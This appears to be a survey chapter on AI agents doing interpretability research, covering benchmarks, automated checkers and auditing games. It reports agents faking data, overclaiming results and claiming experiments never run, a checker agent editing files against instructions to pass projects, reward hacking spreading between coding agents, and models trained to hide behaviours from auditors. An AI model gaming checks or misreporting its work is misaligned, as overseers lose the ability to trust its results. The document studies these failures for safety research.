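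In one case study, Mechanist examined how language models confuse facts with people's beliefs. Suppose a model has learned that the 2026 World Cup final was in New Jersey, and a user tells it that James believes it was in Los Angeles. The model may then answer Los Angeles when asked where the final was, or New Jersey when asked what James believes. Mechanist searched Pythia-1B, a small open model, for the attention heads involved. Switching off one head cut accuracy on questions about James's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts was still 71% and the model's general ability to predict text hardly changed.

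Switching off three other heads cut accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy about James's belief to 100%, as one would expect if the model had started repeating the stated belief regardless of the question. These are proper causal tests with a clear result, on a question that people hadn't already answered for the agent. But Wang and colleagues present only four case studies, and a few successes aren't enough to estimate how often runs end in a sound discovery.

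### Research agents in daily use

Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes several months of using such agents at an interpretability company. In an early trial, researchers gave their agent, Scribe, a DNA model (Evo 2), an SAE trained on that model and the genome of a common bacterium. They asked it only to find interesting features. Scribe picked out one that responds to genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's machinery for making proteins. The researchers were surprised to see that it was a feature they and their collaborators had already reported in their own paper on Evo 2.

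The most useful thing Goodfire gave its agents was a computational notebook, which human researchers use to run code in small pieces. An agent that works with ordinary scripts may wait several minutes for a large model to load, hit a trivial error on the next line and have to start again. In a notebook, the model stays loaded and the agent reruns only the faulty piece. Notebooks also keep the code, results and comments together, which helps the people who have to check them.

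The agents were biased towards optimism. An agent that couldn't get real data because of a bug might make some up and produce the chart it expected to see. Agents described poor results as meaningful signals, or reported only the one success in a hundred attempts. They also mistook the results of bugs for breakthroughs, accepting a suspicious 100% accuracy. A coding agent can run a test suite to check whether its program works, but there is no equivalent for a research finding, and the agents lacked the experience to tell when a result was too good to be true.

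Goodfire had some success using one model to criticise another. For example, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Goodfire expected many of the bad habits to fade as models improved. It was also relaxed about unreviewed results. A researcher can ignore unread experiments and carry on, whereas a company that relies on software it doesn't understand is stuck with it. Even so, Goodfire found that human checking was the main limit on how many experiments it could use, which is the problem the verified share represents.

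### Agents against expert choices

Goodfire's evidence is anecdotal, and its agents ran on 2025 models. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) compares newer agents' choices with those of experts. Each task names a concept, such as cats, Portuguese or clinical symptoms, and the agent has to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in an SAE trained on Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent writes its own test sentences, sees which features respond and can compare any number of candidates before submitting one. Tan and colleagues ran ten agents three times on each of 20 concepts.

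They scored the submitted features on three measures. *Rank* is about how strongly a feature responds to text about the concept, compared with all the other features in the SAE. If the agent's feature comes in at position r on average and the expert's at position r*, then

Rank = 100 × 2r* / (r + r*)

An agent that matches the expert scores 100. If the expert's feature is typically 10th and the agent's 30th, the agent scores 50.

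*Selectivity* is 100 × (2p − 1), where p is the probability that a text about the concept activates the feature more strongly than a control text does, so chance performance (p = 0.5) scores zero. The controls include near misses, such as English sentences about Portuguese.

*Steering* tests whether the feature can change what the model writes. GPT-4o rates how strongly the model's answers express the concept when the feature is amplified, on a scale from 0 to 4. The score is the improvement over the better of two controls (no steering and steering in a random direction), as a percentage of the maximum rating of 4.

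| Measure | Expert feature | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 100 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Selectivity | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Steering | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |
| Average of the three | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) |

The best agents were close to the experts at distinguishing the concept from its near misses. A selectivity of 92.9 means that a text about the concept scores higher than a control about 96% of the time, compared with over 99% for the experts' features. The gap in steering was much larger. Amplifying the experts' features raised the judge's rating by about 2.3 points out of 4, while amplifying the best agent's features raised it by less than 1.3.

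Part of that gap comes from the set-up. The agents could measure how features responded to text, but they could not steer with a feature before submitting it. Some of the expert features came from a public list of features known to steer well. A human expert with only the agents' tools might also have lost points on steering.

The agents' misreadings are harder to excuse because they had the relevant numbers. In one run, Claude Opus 5 was looking for a Portuguese feature and sensibly tested its candidate on the same sentence in three languages. The feature's activity was 3.8 on the Portuguese, 1.2 on the Spanish and 4.5 on the English, but Opus 5 submitted it anyway. Opus 5 scored 13.9 overall, while Kimi K3 found the experts' own feature and scored 95. GLM-5.2, looking for clinical symptoms, chose a feature that responded strongly to a medical history with no symptoms in it, and called this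 response negligible in its report. Tan and colleagues found that agents frequently misinterpreted measurements in this way, even after designing good experiments.

Opus 5 was careful, however, when it searched for a cat feature. It found one that responded well to sentences about cats, with an activity of 32.9. It then tried "Copycat killer", which scored 44, and "Catalytic converter", which scored 24.5. The feature was responding to the letters c-a-t, so Opus 5 rejected it and chose the experts' feature. A user could not have known from the two tasks that the agent would handle one well and the other badly, so someone would have to check both.

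Searching more didn't reliably improve scores. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 115 test sentences per task on average and Opus 5 compared 80 features, while Kimi K3 used only 39 sentences and 32 features but scored slightly higher than Opus 5 and much higher than Sol. General ability was a better predictor, as the agents' scores had a rank correlation of 0.8 with their positions on a broad index of AI capability. If that continues, agents will get better at this work without any effort from interpretability researchers, which is one reason to wait.

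### Explaining circuits

HyVE had a different task, which was to explain what components did after researchers had already located them. Khan and colleagues tested it with four language models on 84 small circuits, which have 163 components in total and perform tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. The circuits come from human-written programs that were built into networks, so the correct role of every component is on record.

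| Result | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components given the correct general role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Circuits whose overall task it identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

There were only five general roles, and an agent that always chose the most common one would have been right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a stricter test, and even the best agent scored far below the maximum on them. The scoring was deliberately conservative, because two models judged each description and only the lower score counted.

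The three commercial models had more trouble testing hypotheses than forming them. Khan and colleagues checked a sample of 17 components by hand and found that nearly all of these models' hypotheses followed from what they had observed. But in one circuit that flags words typical of spam, an agent suggested that an MLP was combining information from earlier words, then planned an experiment that would show whether the MLP mattered but not whether it combined anything. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed, often because of mistakes with array shapes or software libraries. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests were weaker.

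Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, which used the same Claude model without HyVE's fixed sequence of steps. It identified the overall task as often as HyVE did, in 77% of cases, but ran a causal test in only 15 of the 31. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other 4 it worked out the answer from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. HyVE's rules made the agent collect evidence that it would often have skipped, a difference that can't be seen from the final answers alone.

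The last test was a circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, that adds three numbers. The circuit has ten components, some of which look important but have little effect on the answer. Human raters judged that Claude described eight correctly and two partly correctly. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had identified the most tasks among the small circuits, got one right and seven wrong, mainly because it treated signs of the answer inside the model as causes of the answer. One circuit is not enough to rank the models, but success on artificial circuits may be a poor guide to success on real ones.

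All these models now have successors, and neither study tested the strongest public models as of December 2026, which were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Results from SAEScientist-Bench suggest steady but modest progress between versions. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.8 points more than Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.9 more than GPT-5.5, but the best agent was still 20 points behind the experts. The gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is also smaller than the variation between Opus 4.8's runs. Newer models probably write much less faulty code, since developers train them most on programming. It is less clear that they have stopped misreading results, because developers have no simple way to check a model's interpretation of an experiment and reward it for being right.

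### What people supplied

Every one of these agents depended on decisions that people had made beforehand.

| Agent or test | Tools | Starting point | How people judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIA | Programs to find, generate and edit images | One neuron to describe | Whether the label predicted activity on new images |
| InterpAgent | Statistical search, software for reading activations | Prompts sorted into groups | Seven scores for each label |
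| Mechanist | 32 methods, a database of 13,000 studies | A research goal | Reproduction of known results, experts' ratings |
| HyVE | Functions for reading and patching components | A circuit already located | Roles known in advance |
| SAEScientist-Bench | A program for measuring features | A concept and one layer of the model | Hidden test sentences, features chosen by experts |

The case for building now rests largely on these contributions, and some will probably last longer than others. Fixed instructions about how an agent must work can become obsolete quickly. MAIA originally had to put all the code for an experiment into a single function. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* dropped that rule so that the agent could write code more freely, but it kept tools for finding, generating and editing images. Good tools may not need to be made specially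 for agents. Goodfire advises against worrying too much about this, because agents benefit most from clear, well-documented software that human researchers should have had anyway. It has released its notebook system and a set of practice problems taken from published interpretability papers.

The choice of question and the measure of success are harder to leave to the agent. InterpAgent's quick search worked because someone had already separated single from double quotation marks. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent went wrong because it was pursuing the wrong score. Khan and colleagues could tell a correct explanation from a plausible one because they had a record of what each component did, which doesn't exist for most components of a commercial model.

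## Checking what agents report

Checking an agent's research still takes hours of an expert's time. In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), experts examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 of them by agents, and spent an average of 2.2 hours on each. At that rate, a researcher who did nothing else could check about 18 projects in a 40-hour week. Three agents that each finished one project a day would produce 21 a week.

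With the verified share v held fixed in the formula, tripling the agents' output from 10 team-years to 30 raised the useful total U from 4 to 10. But if expert hours are the limit, people can verify only so much in a year, whatever the agents produce. If that amount is 3 team-years, then at s = 30, v falls to 0.1 and U stays at 4. Halving the time per check would raise the verified output to 6 team-years and U to 7, provided enough of the agents' work is correct.

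Mathematics largely avoids the problem because software such as Lean can check every step of a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI research systems and concluded that the systems' discoveries are trustworthy when a verifier, rather than the model itself, decides which results count. Most of the systems they examined had no such verifier. Of 24 systems, 83% had public code, but only 38% provided the random seeds or logs that an outsider would need to reproduce a run. In interpretability, activation patching can show that a component matters, but no program can yet determine whether an English description of what the component does is correct.

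### Agreement with published answers

Researchers often test an agent on a problem that people have already solved. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits from published papers. One performs indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent received 20 example prompts and a list of the circuit's components, and had to work out what each component does.

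The agent could patch activations, see which earlier words an attention head draws on, and use the logit lens, which shows what words the activity partway through the model would predict. On average it made 14 tool calls per component over four or five rounds. Claude then grouped the components that seemed to do the same job. To score the descriptions, GPT-5 matched each one to the closest explanation in the original paper. A match counted as correct if that explanation belonged to the right component.

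By this measure the agent came fairly close to the human experts, but so did a one-shot version that received a fixed set of results and ran no experiments. The test was also lenient, because GPT-5 chose among at most seven human explanations per circuit. For one circuit there were only two, so a random guess would have been right half the time.

Some of the human answers were also doubtful. A published analysis described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, as a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word just before the current one. The agent didn't consistently find that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label may fit the prompts the original researchers used, but an agent that reported the wider behaviour accurately would have lost points for it.

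Recall of published results is harder to detect. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without letting it run anything, it listed the attention heads by number and gave their published functions. GPT-5, the judge, showed signs of knowing them too. For another circuit, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one. But Claude never mentioned recognising the IOI task during the experiments. Its reports looked like independent work because they mostly avoided the original IOI paper's terminology and contained mistakes.

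To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of noise into its experimental results. Accuracy barely changed until the results were more than 70% noise, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that the agent was using the evidence. Before the drop, the agent may have stayed accurate by relying on memory, or because enough of the real pattern was still visible through the noise.

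Comparing final answers also doesn't measure the quality of the method. The agent invented sensible new prompts, for example replacing the two people with a company and its client to see whether the head depended on names. The one-shot version couldn't do that, but it scored about the same.

### A test without human answers

Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should have little effect on the model's predictions. For each pair of heads, they swapped the weights that determine which tokens a head attends to, and separately the weights that determine what information it passes on, and measured how much the predictions changed each time. The distance between the two heads is the average of the two changes.

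The silhouette score measures how well a grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. If a is a head's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group, the head's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. The grouping's score is the average over all heads and lies between −1 and 1.

| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent (average) | One-shot (average) |
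|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI in GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI in Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The test clearly separates random groups from the experts' groups, and it shows a gap between agents and experts on entity tracking that calling the agents "competitive" would hide. But even the experts' groups score close to zero on coloured objects, so either that published grouping is poor or the measure is missing something. The test also doesn't check the descriptions, so an agent could group the heads perfectly and still give every group the wrong function. If agents could see the score, they could group heads by swap distance and do well without explaining anything. Haklay and colleagues present the test only as a proof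 of concept.

Scores for feature labels have a comparable weakness. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined a common test in which a language model sees a label and a text with some words marked, and decides whether the marked words fit the label. On Neuronpedia, a public website that stores such tests, a feature's strongest response is nearly always in the middle of the 17-token texts on which it is active. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. Across 500 features of GPT-2, its accuracy was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the label. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. A rule that only counts the marks depends less on that reconstruction and still reached 0.969.

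The language models probably weren't using this trick, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But a high score can't show that a label is good if a method that doesn't use the label scores higher. As an easy remedy, Chen cut texts at random points and compared real labels with shuffled ones. One scoring model's predictions then correlated with the features' activity at 0.331 for real labels and 0.013 for shuffled ones.

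### Rerunning the research

Checks on a whole project have to go beyond its written conclusions. Agents in SAEScientist-Bench misread measurements in their own logs, and a reader of the final report would have had no reason to suspect it. Chenhao Tan, a co-author of *The Story is Not the Science*, has described agents that claimed to have run ablations (switching a component off to see what changes) when their code contained none. Another agent "validated" a circuit by checking that each component was on the list of components it had started with.

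Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent to catch such failures. It runs on Claude Code and requires a plan, the code and data, a guide to the code and a report. Separate agents then fill in a pass-or-fail checklist under three headings.

Coherence means that the plan, code, results and conclusions match, and that the project followed its instructions. For reproducibility, one agent reruns the code, and another repeats the study from the plan and code without seeing the report, because seeing the expected conclusion could lead it to reach the same one. A further agent compares the two sets of results, allowing a difference of 5%. For generalisability, an agent uses the finding to predict the outcome in another model or on new data, and has up to three attempts to find a case where the prediction holds.

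In ten of the 30 projects, an agent tried to replicate a known result. In another ten, an agent investigated an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were published projects by people. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. These figures overstate the problems, because a project failed a check if it failed in any of three runs, and many failures were coding errors that the research agent had fixed in its next step. The projects passed about three-quarters of the individual checks. Those by people passed 79%, only slightly more than the two groups of agent projects (75% and 76%).

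One large difference was that none of the 20 agent projects passed the check for error bars or other measures of uncertainty, while six of the ten human projects did. Some of the agents' conclusions were plainly wrong. In its replication of the IOI study, one agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2% of the full model's. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the full set, so the shortcut had made the result look slightly worse, but readers of the report could not have known that.

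A published human project on removing concepts from language models also had missing experiments. It reported tests against attacks and an analysis of the model's internals, but its repository contained code for neither. The researchers may well have run both, but that makes little difference to someone trying to verify the result.

MechEvalAgent agreed with the experts on more than 80% of checks. It found 67 of the 87 problems they had found and 51 that they had missed. Checking an agent's project usually took it less than half an hour. Versions that could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time on average and failed too many projects. Running the code was therefore essential for judging projects fairly and finding more faults.

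The generalisability results deserve less weight. A finding needs to hold in only one new case to pass. The checker also sometimes tested only a loose version of the finding, such as whether the early layers of another model do roughly the same thing, which the experts didn't think was enough.

### Who checks the checker

An agent that checks research can have the same faults as one that does research. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited a project's files so that it could pass the project, even though its instructions forbade edits. Bai and colleagues restricted its access to the files and tracked every change. MechEvalAgent also tended to use any ambiguity in the checklist as a reason to pass a project, and it occasionally altered code it was supposed to rerun unchanged.

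The evidence that it works is also weaker than the agreement rate suggests. Only one expert reviewed each project, all three experts were co-authors of the study, and they used the same checklist as the agent. The experts and the agent would both miss a problem that the checklist doesn't mention, and their agreement rate would not fall. Chenhao Tan had said of an earlier version that nobody knew how to evaluate such an evaluator.

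A study of machine learning projects outside interpretability gives a better idea of a checker's error rate, because people audited the projects first. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with 188 projects by an automated research system. They couldn't audit 92 of them, mostly because data or trained models were missing. In 28 of the other 96, the code didn't match the report, and only 33 of the 96 reproduced their reported results. Eight of those 33 had mismatched code, so rerunning the code would not have exposed the mismatch.

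Their automated auditor, ReAgent, correctly judged both whether the code matched and whether the results reproduced for 71% of the projects. OpenAI's general coding agent, Codex, did so for 35% with the same underlying model. An auditor that always answered "the code matches, but the results don't reproduce" would have scored 45%. ReAgent missed 5 of the 28 mismatched projects, and its reported accuracy implies that it wrongly flagged 16 others. ReAgent is accurate enough to help an expert decide where to look first, but not to certify a result that a safety decision depends on.

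Adding more checkers helps less if they tend to miss the same problems. MechEvalAgent missed 23% of the problems that the experts found. Three checkers with that miss rate would together miss only about 1% of problems if their mistakes were unrelated, but still 23% if they all missed the same ones. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, expect automated safety research to contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Their reason is that research agents share weights, training data and methods, so ten studies by these agents may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. The people reading the studies also share biases. The essay *Automation collapse* says that researchers don't yet have well-developed arguments for how they would recognise correct automated safety work.

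### Scoring a method by what it helps predict

*Prospects for Alignment Automation* (2025) proposes scoring an interpretability method by how much it helps another agent predict what a model will do, which avoids having to judge explanations at all. If the method has found real structure inside the model, those predictions should become more accurate or take less compute.

The procedure uses a target model M and two agents. A research agent writes an interpretability method I, which is a piece of code. The code processes M once, without any information about the tasks to come, and stores an interpretation v, such as a trained SAE or a set of circuits. A second agent, the execution agent, then attempts prediction tasks that the research agent has never seen. It does each task twice, once with only black-box methods and once with v and I. The reward is

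R = Eₜ[ Rₜ( Eₓ[ I(x, t, v) ] ) ]

where E means an average. Reading from the inside, the method uses v to make a prediction about input x in task t, the predictions are averaged over inputs, Rₜ turns the result into a reward for that task, and the rewards are averaged over tasks.

In the more detailed version, Rₜ depends on how much accuracy improves over the black-box attempt and how much computation the execution agent saves. In an invented example, the agent predicts correctly 70% of the time using 100 units of computation without the interpretation, and 75% of the time using 40 units with it. If each percentage point of accuracy gained adds 1 to the reward and each unit saved adds 0.1, the reward is 5 + 6 = 11. A method that reached the same 75% but needed 200 units would score 5 − 10 = −5. The reward has to count computation because black-box methods can solve many of these tasks by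 brute force.

One proposed task is to estimate how well a model could perform with the best possible prompt. Another is to predict which of several training examples would improve it most. Finding the answers by trial and error takes a lot of work, but someone can do it once and reuse the answers to score every method. By the proposal's estimate, about 25 tasks would be enough. Hiding the test tasks discourages narrow tricks, since a detector built for one task is unlikely to help with another.

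Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, ran a similar loop on much simpler models, which predict a number from a table of data. A coding agent repeatedly redesigned the models, and GPT-4o tried to answer questions about each one from a printed description. The best designs kept their advantage on 157 questions the agent hadn't seen during development. One predicted almost as accurately as a leading black-box model, and GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 17% for the black-box model. But the agent could design models that are easy to describe, whereas interpretability researchers have to explain models that already exist. Singh and colleagues also had to tell the agent not to print the answers to the test questions in the description.

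Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained an assistant to predict a language model's behaviour from a short list of concepts extracted from the model's activity. This shows that behaviour can serve as a training signal, but they trained a single method and did not have an agent invent new ones.

### Where the scoring breaks down

The scheme depends on tasks with checkable answers, and some of the most important safety questions don't have them. Searching for inputs that make a model behave badly requires deciding what counts as bad, and at that scale another model would have to decide. The proposal rules out such judges as training targets, because a method optimised hard enough against a judge will learn the judge's quirks. Long-term hidden goals are a separate problem, because if a model is working towards something far beyond the length of any test input,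 a method may predict its short-term behaviour well without ever representing the goal. The proposal describes telling deliberate underperformance from honest failure as more promising, since this probably depends on some of the same structures as predicting a model's best performance.

This steers automated research towards what people can already measure. Anthropic researchers tested whether agents could correct failures such as deception and sycophancy, partly because public benchmarks for those failures already existed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* points out that benchmarks such as honesty tests are proxies for what developers want to know, and that judging how well a proxy carries over to a more capable AI is among the hardest tasks to supervise.

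Readers of the 2025 proposal also found that its formula and pseudo-code differ. In the formula, one method both interprets the model and makes the predictions, but in the pseudo-code the execution agent makes the predictions and only the research agent learns. One commenter asked how a fixed execution agent could use a new representation from the research agent, since something has to apply an SAE to each new problem. The commenter also noticed that the loop never calls the research agent to write a new method, although it keeps updating that agent.

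The reply was that the execution agent is meant to stay fixed, so that an interpretation earns a reward only if an outsider can use it without special training. The agent should also have had limited access to the target model, which the first version left out by mistake. This is reasonable, but it means the score measures a method together with a particular user. A real discovery could score nothing because the execution agent can't use it, and a better execution agent might change the ranking. The loop also updates the research agent with rewards from the supposedly hidden tasks, so over many rounds it would start to fit them. This is easy to fix by running a final test on tasks that have played no part in training.

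Another comment was that the winning method might not be interpretable to people at all, and this was accepted in the reply. That outcome is easily compatible with the proposal's guesses about where progress would stall for a year once the scoring had first succeeded.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| A full translation of the network into human concepts | 5% |
| General parts, such as features or circuits, that explain much of the model's performance | 35% |
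| A collection of separate predictors with no overall insight | 25% |
| Methods that work on behaviour alone beat interpretability | 15% |
| Something else | 20% |

Even someone optimistic enough to design the scheme therefore gives only a 40% chance to outcomes that would clearly help people understand the model. The other outcomes might still be useful for monitoring, but a steadily rising score under this scheme would be weak evidence that anyone understands the model better.

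### Shortcuts that spread between agents

So far, each error has come from a single project. But research agents increasingly read each other's code and notes, so a bad method can spread among them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. Vaid forbade the agents to write code to suit the test and told them to report any task they couldn't complete. Vaid ran most of the 17 experiments on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

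When working alone, 7% of its agents cheated, compared with 94% when a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Catching a cheat did not always stop the next agent from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, about a third, still cheated, even though the cheat was nearly always labeled "rejected".

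A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early. With a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when it showed that it had. Starting a new agent also helped. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. New agents working from the first agents' notes cheated 39% of the time, only slightly more than usual.

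All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and he usually planted the first cheat himself, so the rates won't carry over directly to interpretability. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But an interpretability agent could easily start evaluating a circuit on the 20 examples that suit it, particularly if an automated check had accepted a project that did so. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected work from the shared record stops cheating from spreading, though this precaution would take little effort.

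### What people need to build first

Agents can already do much of the routine checking, such as rerunning code, comparing a report with its logs, swapping attention heads and repeating a test with shuffled labels. They will get better at this as coding models improve, so there is little reason for people to spend years perfecting tools for it now. But someone had to notice that a label score could be meaningless before anyone could ask an agent to run the control.

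People need to start sooner on test problems with trustworthy answers. A published circuit loses value as a test once models have memorised it, and some published answers were incomplete. Researchers could keep a private set of solved problems, or build small networks whose workings they know, as Khan and colleagues did. Once people have settled the design, agents could produce thousands of variants. Work on the hidden tasks for the 2025 scoring scheme divides in the same way, with people choosing what is worth predicting and agents doing the resource-intensive search for the answers.

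Researchers could test the checkers by planting faults in sound projects, such as removing an experiment that the report claims or restricting a measurement to a few favourable examples, and counting how often the checker catches them. People should choose the kinds of fault, because a model asked to invent them will probably produce ones it can already detect. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using automated researchers to do a huge amount of the work of testing and improving evaluation methods. That is plausible once people have a small set of test cases they trust.

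Experts would then spend their time on random audits. If they examined 60 randomly chosen projects that a checker had passed and found no serious error, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the passed projects contained one. At 2.2 hours per project, the audit would take one person a little over three weeks, whether the agents had produced 600 projects or 60,000. The calculation assumes that the experts would recognise any serious error, but in the 30 projects that Bai and colleagues examined, the experts missed 51 problems that the agent found.

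## Whether agents gain from tools that read a model's internals

A correct finding about a model's internals may not help someone decide whether the model is safe. The case for building white-box tools now depends on whether agents do better safety work with them, which researchers test with auditing games. They train a model organism to have a hidden behaviour, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to avoid admitting it. An agent that knows nothing about the training then tries to find the behaviour, sometimes with white-box tools and sometimes only by talking to the model. The difference between its success rates with and without the tools measures how much they help.

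Human teams played these games first, and in 2025 three of four teams discovered the hidden objective of a model trained by Marks and colleagues. But a team that knows the answer can't play again, so comparing many tools this way is hard. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers replaced the teams with agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, using the same model. The model had been trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of the biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide its reason for doing so.

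*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2025 agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The first SAE may therefore have been little more than an indirect way to search the training data for incriminating documents, which an auditor with access to that data could do directly.

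### AuditBench

Testing tools on one model with one secret gives too little evidence to choose between them. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many ordinary answers. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, appear only in special circumstances.

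Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. Many then confessed to the behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. The milder training gave the models examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stricter training also marked their earlier confessions as bad answers.

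The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess described the behaviour. The agent could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 conditions it had one extra tool. It did 16 runs on each model in each condition.

The five white-box tools were an SAE, the logit lens, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activity) and two kinds of steering, one towards honesty and one towards confession. Among the black-box tools, prefilling let the agent write the first words of the model's answer, user sampling made the model write the user's next message, and text completion made it continue plain text outside the chat format. Each of these three also had a version with a helper, a second model that wrote a varied batch of prompts, ran them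 and gave the agent the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

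The value of the white-box tools depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the model.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stricter | −3.8 points |

The four groups are the same size, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out across all 56 models. Honesty steering lowers the average considerably, because steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. The other four white-box tools average roughly 3 points above ordinary chat, which is still small compared with the 16 to 22 points that the helpers' tools added.

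However, the black-box lead depends partly on how the models were trained. Text completion with a helper succeeded on more than 80% of attempts with the document-trained models, which implies a rate of about 31% on the others. Models trained on documents about their own behaviour tend to reproduce them when asked to continue a text, but a real model with a hidden problem may not have been trained on any such documents. On the conversation-trained models with the stricter training, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

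Sheshadri and colleagues also found what they call a tool-to-agent gap. While developing the tools, they tested them without an agent by having a judge decide whether a tool's output was informative about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent succeed.

In one case the SAE worked as intended. Some models were biased against AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On the document-trained version with milder training, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting. It succeeded 8 times with the SAE, which showed features about AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded 14 times with the activation oracle and 15 times with prefilling and a helper.

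Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers expected by the tests. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tested for the cheating. Agents made similar mistakes with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic during conversations, and agents mistook this for sycophancy.

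### Activation oracles

An SAE gives an agent a list of features to interpret, whereas an activation oracle answers its questions in English. To build one, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They run the original model on some text and record its activity at certain words. Then they give the oracle a question about that activity, preceded by a row of placeholders. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds one recorded vector v to the oracle's own activity h at each placeholder:

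h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h makes the two equally strong, wherever v came from.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions a model had received, answering yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a film review was positive), and predicting the words just before or after the recorded activity. The examples included no activity from models with implanted secrets. For a 70-billion-parameter model, training took only 90 hours of computing on one high-end chip.

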